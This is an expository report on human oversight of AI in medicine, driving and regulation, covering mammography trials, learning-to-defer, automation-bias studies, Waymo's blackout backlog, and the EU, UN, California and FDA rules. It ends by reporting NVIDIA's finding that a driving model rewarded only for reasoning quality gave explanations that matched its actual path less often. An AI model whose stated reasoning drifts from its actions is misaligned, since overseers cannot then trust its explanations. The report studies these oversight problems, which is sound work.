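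Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set out to show that AI support was at most 20 percent worse, and the upper end of the interval, 18 percent worse, is just within that limit. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the result as a 12 percent reduction, but the interval also includes no change and a modest increase. The trial is good evidence that radiologists using AI support can do far fewer readings without missing more cancers, but it is weaker evidence that they miss fewer.

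The radiologists also used their own judgment. The software flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and the radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9 percent and dismissed about 400. Recalling all of them would have raised recalls from 1,110 to about 1,500. Some dismissals may have been mistakes, but the whole group had only 82 interval cancers, so at least about 300 of the dismissed women did not have one.

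MASAI tested two changes at once, sorting cases and marking images, so it can't show how much each contributed. It was also limited to one country's programme, one make of mammography machine and one AI system, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

### Learning to defer

MASAI's designers chose the threshold for a second reading. In *learning to defer*, a program instead learns from past cases which new cases the software should decide and which it should pass to a person.

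A well-known medical example is CoDoC, which Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It uses the diagnostic software's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each past case to estimate the range of scores in which clinicians were right more often than the software. It then refers new cases with scores in that range to clinicians, without analysing the scans itself.

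Suppose past cases show the following error rates.

| Software's score | Share of cases | Software wrong | Clinicians wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 1% | 3% |
| Middle | 20% | 25% | 12% |
| High | 10% | 5% | 8% |

The software alone would be wrong in 6.2 percent of all cases, and the clinicians alone in 5.3 percent. If the software decides the cases with low and high scores and refers the rest to the clinicians, the error rate falls to 3.6 percent, and the clinicians see only a fifth of the cases.

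In a simulation on past mammograms from the UK, CoDoC produced 25 percent fewer false positives than double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66 percent less work for clinicians. The simulation used decisions the clinicians had already made in ordinary practice, when no system was referring cases to them.

The gain also depends on people doing well on the cases that the software handles poorly, and they do not always do so. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians decided how to treat complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI model had done poorly on cases of this kind. Without advice, the physicians chose the best treatment in only 106 of 225 decisions, or 47 percent.

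Simulations like CoDoC's also assume that a clinician who receives a referred case decides it as if the software did not exist.

### How a referral changes the reviewer's decision

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with severe breathing problems and chose treatments for them. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none.

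Each clinician first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, half of the clinicians saw the AI's prediction for every condition. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, which the researchers included to make the test more realistic. The researchers could withhold every wrong prediction because they knew the true diagnoses, and no real detector would be that accurate. The results below cover only the predictions that the researchers had marked for withholding.

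| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still missed more of the treatments that patients needed. They may have read "defers to you" as a hint that the condition was absent, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare the two groups reliably.

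The overall difference between 62 and 55 percent was not statistically significant, and the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the change. Even so, the study shows that designers should measure reviewers' errors on cases that a system has referred to them. The reject rule gives the wrong answer if the reviewer's error rate comes from ordinary practice. In the example with three ranges of scores, suppose that referral raises the clinicians' error rate on the middle cases from 12 to 20 percent. The overall error rate then rises from 3.6 to 5.2 percent, which is hardly better than having clinicians decide every case.

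### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice

Many systems assess every case and leave the final decision to a person, who then has to work out when the assessment is wrong. Training alone doesn't guarantee that the person will do so.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent. The others, for whom the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases, averaged 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If it came entirely from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*,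 notes that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

Supporting evidence can make both good and bad advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Physicians who were wrong adopted the model's correct answer 64 percent of the time, and physicians who were right kept their answer 65 percent of the time when the model was wrong. When the advice came with a supporting citation, physicians adopted correct advice 77 percent of the time, up from 34, but resisted wrong advice 35 percent of the time, down from 92.

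These figures give a rough test of when a human decision is worth having. When a physician and a model disagree and one of them is right, rates of 64 and 65 percent mean that the physician's final decision is right about 64 percent of the time, whichever of them started with the right answer. That is much better than always following the model if the model is right in half of the disagreements, but worse if it is right in 80 percent of them. As models improve, reviewers must therefore be more discerning to improve on them, unless they see only the cases in which the model is weak.

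A reviewer who agrees with an AI's wrong answer may have been wrong without its help. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) covers 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologist's final answer matched the AI's wrong answer in 93. In 81 of those 93 cases, the pathologist had already been wrong without help. In only 12 did the pathologist change a right answer to the AI's wrong one, while pathologists changed 477 wrong answers to right ones after AI help.

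People can also be misled when software gives no warning. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same images with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors, but it is directly relevant to referral because a system that refers only some cases also gives reviewers a reason to be less careful with the rest.

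The opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, receives less attention. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 ear specialists and trainees to diagnose 100 images, first alone and then three months later with AI suggestions. The AI diagnosed 95 of the images correctly. The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's 499 times, and they rejected its suggestion in 104 of those cases. Their final diagnosis was correct in only 33 of the 104.

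The professors, the most senior doctors in that study, accepted the AI's suggestion least often. They had been much more accurate than the senior trainees without the AI, but with it they reached 89.7 percent accuracy and the trainees reached 93.8 percent. The test favoured the AI somewhat, because the researchers had excluded every image on which two experts disagreed. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examining the oesophagus likewise disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16 percent of cases. Outside medicine, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that both US military cadets and members of the public rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

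Telling people to be more sceptical would therefore trade one mistake for the other. Reviewers need a way to tell good advice from bad. One trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave physicians a traffic-light rating beside each recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. The rating was based on the average judgement of three other language models. The trial also told physicians how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not. This is promising, but the rating is also automated advice, and it will mislead reviewers when all of the models make the same mistake.

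Making corrections easier may also help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. A reviewer who can approve a case with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it has the same incentive to leave errors uncorrected.

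### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 reduces human review in stages. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

| Patients | What a physician does |
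|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The short list of drugs is a hard limit, and it probably does more for safety than the later reviews. The system can't prescribe a drug that is not on the list, however badly it misjudges a patient. But the list does not help a patient whose rash is not acne and who needs a different treatment.

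Only the first stage can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. The later stages measure how well the system is working, but the measurement is imprecise when few cases are reviewed. If physicians find no serious errors in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 500 cases without one, it could still be as high as 0.6 percent. These figures also assume that the physicians notice every error, which is doubtful given the experiments on automation bias.

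A weekly sample is slower to reveal a problem. Suppose the system writes 300 prescriptions a week, three of them wrong, and a physician checks 30. The sample has about a 27 percent chance of including at least one of the three. On average, the physician would take nearly four weeks to find the first one, and by then the system would have written about 11 wrong prescriptions. That delay may be acceptable for mild skin treatments, but it would not be for insulin.

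The pilot's schedule is based on the number of patients, which is a poor measure of how many kinds of patient the system has seen. The first 500 could include very few with an unusual skin condition. A physician who kept a log of unusual cases could use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how often new kinds were still appearing, and delay the next stage if they were appearing often.

### The San Francisco blackout

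On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's robotaxis had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

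The cars also sometimes sent requests for a person at Waymo to confirm that their plan was safe. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time many cars sent requests at once, and staff could not answer quickly enough. Some cars waited in the road and added to the traffic jams. Police had to direct traffic at some junctions, and the city advised people to stay at home. Waymo eventually paused its service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in groups.

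The blackout was an edge case more for the company's support system than for its cars. Each car had a reasonable rule for dark signals, and asking for confirmation was a reasonable precaution for a single car, but the design failed because hundreds of these requests can arrive at once.

Just after the blackout, Smith offered three explanations, which he labelled as speculation. The power cut might have disrupted the wireless links between the cars and the staff. The links might have worked but the cars' software rejected every suggestion from the staff. Or the company might have had a poor system for ranking, queueing and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo's account of a spike and a backlog fits the third explanation best, though a staff shortage would produce the same pattern.

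Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Answering the oldest request first may not help in such a jam, because the car that sent it may be stuck behind another. The staff need to free the car at the front, and they can identify it only if their software treats the cars as parts of one system.

In February 2026, in reply to questions from US senator Edward Markey, Waymo disclosed that it had about 70 remote-assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time, some of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is one person for roughly 43 cars. The cars drive themselves and most need no help at any given moment, so the ratio is not alarming in itself, but the system relies on few cars needing help at the same time.

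### How a queue gets out of hand

Suppose reviewers can answer 80 requests a minute and normally receive 60. They keep up easily until a power cut raises requests to 200 a minute. (These figures are invented, not Waymo's.)

The queue now grows by 200 − 80 = 120 requests every minute, so after 10 minutes 1,200 cars are waiting. If reviewers answer in order of arrival, the newest request waits 1,200/80 = 15 minutes. If the power then comes back and arrivals return to 60 a minute, reviewers can shorten the queue by only 20 requests a minute, so they need an hour to clear it.

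A waiting car does not send more requests, so the queue grows more slowly. But the car may block others that then need help too, which makes the queue grow faster again.

A manager who looked only at averages would not expect this. One such hour a year, with 140 extra requests a minute, would add 8,400 requests to an annual total of more than 31 million and raise the average from 60 requests a minute to about 60.02.

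Managers usually also allow for random variation, but they typically assume that cars need help independently of one another. Suppose each of *n* = 3,000 cars has a chance *p* = 0.02 of asking for help in a given minute, which gives the average of 60. If the requests are independent, their variance is *np*(1 − *p*) = 58.8, so the standard deviation is about 7.7. A capacity of 80 is 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and requests exceed it in less than 1 percent of minutes.

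Now let *ρ* be the correlation between any two cars' need for help. The variance becomes

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

With *ρ* = 0.01, a correlation that would be almost impossible to notice by watching a pair of cars, the term in square brackets is about 31, and the standard deviation rises from 7.7 to about 43. A capacity of 80 is then less than half a standard deviation above the average. A larger fleet does not solve the problem. With ten times as many cars and ten times the capacity, independent requests would largely average out, leaving capacity about eight standard deviations above the average. With the correlation, capacity would still be less than half a standard deviation above it.

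Edge cases often share a cause. A power cut, a flood, a new type of road sign or a faulty software update affects many cars at once. The UK's 2023 flight-planning failure likewise left staff with far more flight plans than they could type in by hand.

Medical screening could have the same problem. During MASAI, software failures left 342 women's examinations without AI analysis, so two radiologists read each one, as is standard. This fallback is sensible when failures are scattered over 20 months. But if a hospital had cut its staff to match the AI-supported workload, and the software then failed for every patient, its radiologists would face about 1.8 times their usual number of readings, although a mammogram can wait until the next day.

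Those radiologists might also be out of practice. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies, examinations of the large bowel, before and after their clinics introduced AI assistance. In procedures without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall. If using AI did weaken the doctors' skills, reviewers who rely on AI would be less able to decide cases alone when a failure leaves them with more cases to decide.

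### Triage, spare staff and safe defaults

The cheapest remedy is triage, in which reviewers answer the most urgent requests first. Suppose that 50 of the 200 requests a minute come from cars that are blocking a junction or an ambulance. Reviewers can answer all 50 promptly and have capacity left for 30 others. The queue still grows by 120 a minute, but it consists of cars that can wait more safely. Triage requires the system to recognise which cars are urgent, which may be hard in an unusual situation. It also stops working once urgent requests exceed 80 a minute.

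Spare staff add capacity but are expensive. Answering 200 requests a minute without a queue would take two and a half times as many people, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Bainbridge's point about people who watch for something that rarely happens would apply to them too. Staff on call cost less, but they arrive late. If they need 10 minutes to start work, 1,200 cars will be waiting by then, and clearing these in another 10 minutes would require a total capacity of 320 requests a minute, four times the normal level. Sharing staff between cities helps with a local power cut but not with a fault in software that every car uses.

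Asking the existing staff to work faster is risky. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though it recorded too few cases to be sure. But when the AI was wrong, pathologists under time pressure moved closer to its answer. A hurried reviewer may approve whatever the car proposes, and the confirmation then causes delay without adding much safety.

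An advantage of a shared cause is that many of the requests are alike, so one person who has confirmed that a district has lost power could authorise every car there to treat dark signals as four-way stops. Since the blackout, Waymo has similarly given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This replaces hundreds of decisions with one, but a mistake in that decision affects hundreds of cars. Police were directing traffic at some of San Francisco's dark junctions, where following the four-way-stop rule would have been wrong. Waymo had not fully solved that part of the problem almost a year later, as its recall of November 2026 concerned junctions where a person directs traffic.

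The remaining remedy is a safe default, which is an action the system takes if nobody answers within a set time. For a car at a traffic light that is out, this could mean treating the intersection as a four-way stop or pulling over out of traffic. Waiting in the lane is a poor default, and it would not meet Smith's proposed minimum standard for a safe stop.

A default has to settle most cases to prevent a queue. In the example, 140 of the 200 requests a minute come from the power cut and reviewers fall behind by 120 a minute, so the default has to settle at least six out of seven of those 140. If it settles only half of them, 130 requests a minute still reach the reviewers, who can handle 80, and the queue still grows.

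Letting cars proceed without an answer from Waymo's staff loses any protection those answers provided. Judging that loss requires knowing how often staff rejected a car's plan at a dark traffic signal and how many of those rejections were right, which Waymo has not published. If staff approved 9,999 plans out of 10,000, the confirmations were probably causing more danger by blocking roads than they prevented. If staff corrected one plan in 50, cars that get no answer should pull over instead of crossing.

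For a surge with a shared cause, a safe default is the most important of these protections, because it needs no staff, whether it applies to three cars or 3,000. Triage and spare staff can then deal with the cases that the default does not suit. Designers should test whether the default still works when a whole district or fleet fails, because a roadside with room for one parked car may not have room for 50.

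## What the law requires

Spare reviewers, backup brakes and safe defaults cost money, so companies may leave them out unless the law requires them. Several recent texts each cover the limits within which a system may work, its fallback, and what a person must be able to do. As of early December 2026, most did not yet fully bind anyone.

| Text | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
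| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | "High-risk" AI systems | Law since 2024, but these duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving | Countries voted for it in June 2026; it should take effect in late January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Automated driving | In existence since June 2026, but binding only where a country writes it into its own law |
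| California's vehicle rules | Automated vehicles | Final since April 2026; some provisions start later |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | AI in European aviation | Proposal |
| US medical device law | Medical equipment and software | In effect |

### When the new rules start

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives a new start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components used in road traffic and electricity supply, and software that ranks emergency patients. It also gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for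 AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

Articles 14 and 15 do not directly bind makers of cars and aircraft, but EU officials must take those articles into account when they write vehicle and aviation rules.

The UN texts on driving come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29). On 24 June 2026 it voted for the same requirements under two treaties. One version, Regulation 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) still called it a draft in its notice to members on 30 July. It becomes law six months after that notice unless more than one-fifth of the members object. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* puts the membership at 62, so 13 would have to object. That is unlikely, because more than half of the members voted in June, all in favour.

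Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country decides through its own procedures how much of the regulation to adopt, and may decline if it gives written reasons. The United States voted for the regulation. NHTSA is collecting comments on voluntary guidance until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

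### Declared limits

Under Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market must declare the system's accuracy and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that could reduce it. This requirement does not cover most edge cases. For example, the makers of the UK's flight-planning software could have declared that some waypoints share a code, but not the combination of six attributes that stopped the system in 2023.

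The UN rules also require that, inside its declared operational design domain, the car be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The UK Department for Transport, which quotes this standard from the regulation in *Automated Vehicles* (2026), considers it stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

A manufacturer must support its claim with a safety case, which is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. According to minutes in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafters explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. This approach suits edge cases, because a car could pass a fixed list of tests and still fail in a situation that is not on the list.

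The drawback is that companies can interpret the standard differently. The draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the careful driver as a general concept that each manufacturer explains how it applies, and it ranks no method above another. For example, Exponent and Koopman compared the Cruise car with human drivers in different ways after the 2023 crash, and a company could build a safety case on either view. Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, told NHTSA that the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria. It also warned that safety cases could become mere paperwork unless someone independent checks them. That risk is greater in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, than in countries where an approval authority assesses the safety case first.

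California requires both a safety case and a minimum amount of driving. Under the rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then 50,000 without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. If a car completes 50,000 miles without a serious crash, its true serious-crash rate could still be as high as one in about 17,000 miles, at 95 percent confidence. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death, so the test mileage can rule out only a very bad system, and the remaining evidence of safety has to come from the safety case.

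California's more original rule lets people impose limits while the cars are on the road. Local emergency officials can send companies a message declaring a temporary exclusion zone, for example around a fire or a shooting. A company has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its cars to leave, and no others may enter. This helps in situations that no designer could have listed, because a person at the scene recognises the danger and the car only has to leave or stay out of a mapped area. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size and the locations, speeds and weather in which its cars may drive. In November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

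US medical practice relies on narrow limits. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The FDA authorised it only for adults with diabetes not already diagnosed with this damage, and only with a particular camera. The FDA also excluded several groups, including pregnant patients and people with persistent vision loss. Clinic staff can check most of these conditions by asking the patient.

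The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes something similar in NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, which contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI. A concept paper followed in June 2026 as a step towards further rules. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, describes the aim as evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain". It suggests that regulators ask what the system should not be used for and whether its tests covered edge cases.

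### What happens when the system can't continue

The AI Act requires little by way of fallback. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but says only that the means "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Article 14 provides for a stop button or similar control that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". A machine tool has such a state but a ventilator does not, so the ventilator's maker has to find a fallback that the article does not describe.

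The UN rules are more specific. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, distinguishes systems that rely on a "fallback user", who must take over on request, from systems that do not. If the user does not respond, or there is no such user, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition".

The rules specify when a car must reach this condition but not how or where. Under draft guidance, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and GlobalAutoRegs lists stopping in the lane among the acceptable outcomes. Regulation 185 therefore lacks the minimum standard that Smith called for, which would require a working car to use the shoulder when it is clear. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), proposed by the engineering society SAE, would come closer by requiring any car that leaves its operational design domain to aim for a safe location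 and obey traffic rules as it stops.

The reporting duty has the same gap. A manufacturer must report when a car fails to reach the mitigated risk condition. But SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that the text requires no such report when the car reaches that condition in an unsafe place, or conflicts with other traffic on the way. The manufacturer therefore does not have to report a car that stops smoothly in front of a fire station. California's rules instead require companies to report vehicle immobilisations, which should reveal many of these stops.

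California's exclusion zones can conflict with a car's fallback of stopping. A car already inside a zone must leave, but it may have stopped because its software could not interpret the scene, and driving on could be more dangerous than staying. The rules partly address this by requiring companies to give first responders access to a manual override, so a firefighter can move the car.

LumineticsCore has the simplest fallback. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, it gives no result and the patient goes to an eye specialist. It gave a result for 96 percent of patients in the trial that supported its authorisation (published by Michael Abràmoff and colleagues in 2018). A referral takes up the patient's time but is rarely dangerous, because this kind of eye damage usually develops over months or years.

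### What people must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's "capacities and limitations" and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- "remain aware" of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
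- intervene or stop it.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority". A hospital could not meet this requirement by assigning a junior technician who is not allowed to contradict the software. But neither article sets a maximum number of cases per reviewer or a minimum time per case, so an organisation could give competent people more cases than they can properly examine.

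In cars, the duties depend on the level of automation. The UN rule on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, treats such systems as level 2 and requires the driver to supervise them throughout. Recent changes allow a car to overtake on a motorway without the driver's confirmation and with the driver's hands off the wheel, while the car checks that the driver is looking ahead. The European Transport Safety Council objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that this invites the "automation paradox", which is much the same problem as Bainbridge's ironies.

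Regulation 185 lets drivers stop supervising. According to AUTOCRYPT, the regulation requires the system to verify that the user is ready before it transfers control. An older UN rule for automated lane-keeping gives an unresponsive driver at least ten seconds before the car begins an emergency stop.

Some governments already want to change the new text on takeover. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted a set of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. They point out that the regulation does not clearly define when a handover begins. Under their proposals, the handover would work like this:

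1. The car warns the user and suspends any films or games that it had allowed during automated driving.
2. It checks that the user can physically reach the controls, is looking at the relevant parts of the road, and has responded appropriately.
3. It gradually reduces its own control as the user takes over, and increases it again if the vehicle becomes unsafe.
4. If the user is still not properly engaged when the time runs out, it stops the handover and brings the car to a mitigated risk condition.

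These changes fit the evidence on takeover well because a gradual handover would give the driver time to make a mistake and recover. The UK's draft safety principles, by contrast, leave handover to other parts of the country's rules.

California now sets standards for the licences, permits and training of remote staff, and requires companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. The backlog in the San Francisco blackout came from the cars' own requests for confirmation, so these requirements would not necessarily have prevented it. A UK paper on Regulation 185 addresses this problem more directly. It suggests that regulators consider how a car must perform when it expects remote help and does not get it.

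### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring human oversight can make people less safe. Green surveyed 41 policies on algorithms used by governments and found that they assumed people could oversee the algorithms, although the evidence suggested that people generally could not. The policies therefore gave false reassurance about flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

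Suppose a regulator accepts at most 2 dangerous errors in every 1,000 cases, and a system makes 10. The regulator would reject it. But if the system has a human reviewer, and the regulator assumes that the reviewer catches 90 percent of the errors, only 1 remains and the system passes. If the reviewer actually catches 30 percent, 7 remain, and the public faces more than three times the accepted risk because the regulator overestimated the reviewer.

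After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator and decided not to charge Uber, although Uber had given the operator a job that people tend to do badly.

Green's evidence concerns government decisions, and people do not fail at every kind of oversight. Radiologists in the MASAI trial, for example, were mostly right when they dismissed the software's strongest warnings. Green proposes that, before adopting each algorithm, agencies should have to justify using it at all, provide empirical evidence that any human oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

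Such evidence need not be expensive, because testers can plant dangerous errors that may be rare in ordinary use. If reviewers catch all 29 planted errors, the tester can be 95 percent confident that they catch more than 90 percent of errors of that kind, because reviewers who caught only 90 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of a perfect score (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If they miss one, the test needs a total of 46 planted errors to support the same conclusion. The results would still overstate reviewers' performance if they knew they were being tested or if the planted errors were more obvious than real ones. Testers can reduce the first problem by hiding the errors in ordinary work, provided that somebody corrects them before they do harm.

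### Whether the rules demand evidence

The AI Act could meet this standard, depending on how regulators interpret it. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, and the provider's technical file must include an assessment of the oversight measures. Regulators could insist that this assessment include trials with realistic users and planted errors. They could also accept a training course and a warning about automation bias, even though physicians in Pakistan who had completed such a course scored worse when the AI's advice contained errors. Providers assess their own compliance for most Annex III uses, so the outcome depends heavily on technical standards still being prepared.

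Green's objection applies less to Regulation 185, because the regulation requires the car to stop itself if the driver fails to respond. The autumn amendments would add a small test of the driver at every handover. The objection applies more to driver assistance, because the car checks only where the driver is looking.

California's standards for remote staff cover their qualifications but do not measure how well they do the job. The new data on immobilised vehicles could provide some evidence of their performance, but only after something has gone wrong. Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to require companies to report whether remote assistance played a part in an incident and how many miles their cars had driven. With both, a regulator could compare how often remote support fails at different companies.

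EASA comes closest to Green's view. It warns in its paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests asking whether the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. But these are questions for regulators to consider and do not yet bind manufacturers. EASA also suggests that an AI tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. That is reasonable when the check is a separate calculation, but riskier when it is done by a tired engineer who has already read the tool's answer.

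US medical device law provides a good example of evidence and a clear case of the problem Green describes. For LumineticsCore, the FDA relied on a trial in which ordinary clinic staff took the photographs. The device detected 87 percent of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of those without it. Among 1,000 patients, 240 of whom have the disease, those rates mean about 31 missed cases and 68 needless referrals. The FDA's rule for this type of device also requires "human factors validation testing" to show how well the training works for the people who operate it. The trial measured the risk that patients would face because it did not depend on assuming that a doctor would catch the software's mistakes.

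Software that advises a doctor can face much less scrutiny. In 2016 Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a medical device, provided that the clinician can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. The exclusion does not apply to software that analyses medical images, but it can apply to a program that recommends treatments from a patient's written record. A developer can therefore avoid FDA review partly because clinicians can check the advice, without having to show how often they notice when it is wrong.

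## Whether more general systems make fixed limits unnecessary

Rules that require limits, fallbacks and human overseers would matter less if machines could judge unfamiliar situations for themselves. Some developers of self-driving cars believe their systems are approaching this ability. If they are right, step 5 of the argument, which holds that critical uses need all of these protections together, applies only temporarily.

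### The case for general systems

Engineers never finish writing rules, as the UK flight-planning failure and Waymo's recalls illustrate. Tesla scrapped its hand-built driving modules because "codifying human values was really difficult", according to its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes him and Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, who thinks nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

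A broadly trained system may not need the list. A vision-language model learns from huge numbers of images and texts, so it has some information about fires, floods and parades even if no test car ever encountered one. The British company Wayve trains a single network for the whole driving task. Wayve (2026) reports that its system drove in more than 500 cities in one year without being tuned for any of them. This suggests that the system can adapt to new places, but driving in a new city with supervision is easier than driving there without it, and the software that Wayve plans for consumer cars from 2027 will still need a supervising driver.

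Another argument against fixed limits is that people are less reliable than the system. Reviewers accept wrong advice and reject correct advice, and a fixed limit is also a human decision, made earlier and with less information. Whoever set the usual maximum insulin dose had never seen the patient in Nashville. If a system judges better than both its designers and its reviewers, letting either of them overrule it will, on average, lead to worse decisions.

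### Driving models that reason in language

The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes a family of driving models called Alpamayo. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how an early version turns camera images into a path.

1. An encoder converts recent camera images into tokens, and the model also receives the car's recent movement.
2. A vision-language model writes a short explanation that links something in the scene to a decision, such as moving right to avoid construction barriers.
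3. A second network uses the images and the explanation to generate a path for about the next six seconds, as a series of accelerations and turns that a car can physically perform.

The whole cycle took 99 milliseconds in road tests. A car at 30 metres per second covers about 3 metres in that time.

Training the model to write better explanations did not make it follow them. When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, the average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of explanations that matched the planned path fell from 62 to 53 percent. Adding a reward for matching raised that share to 85 percent.

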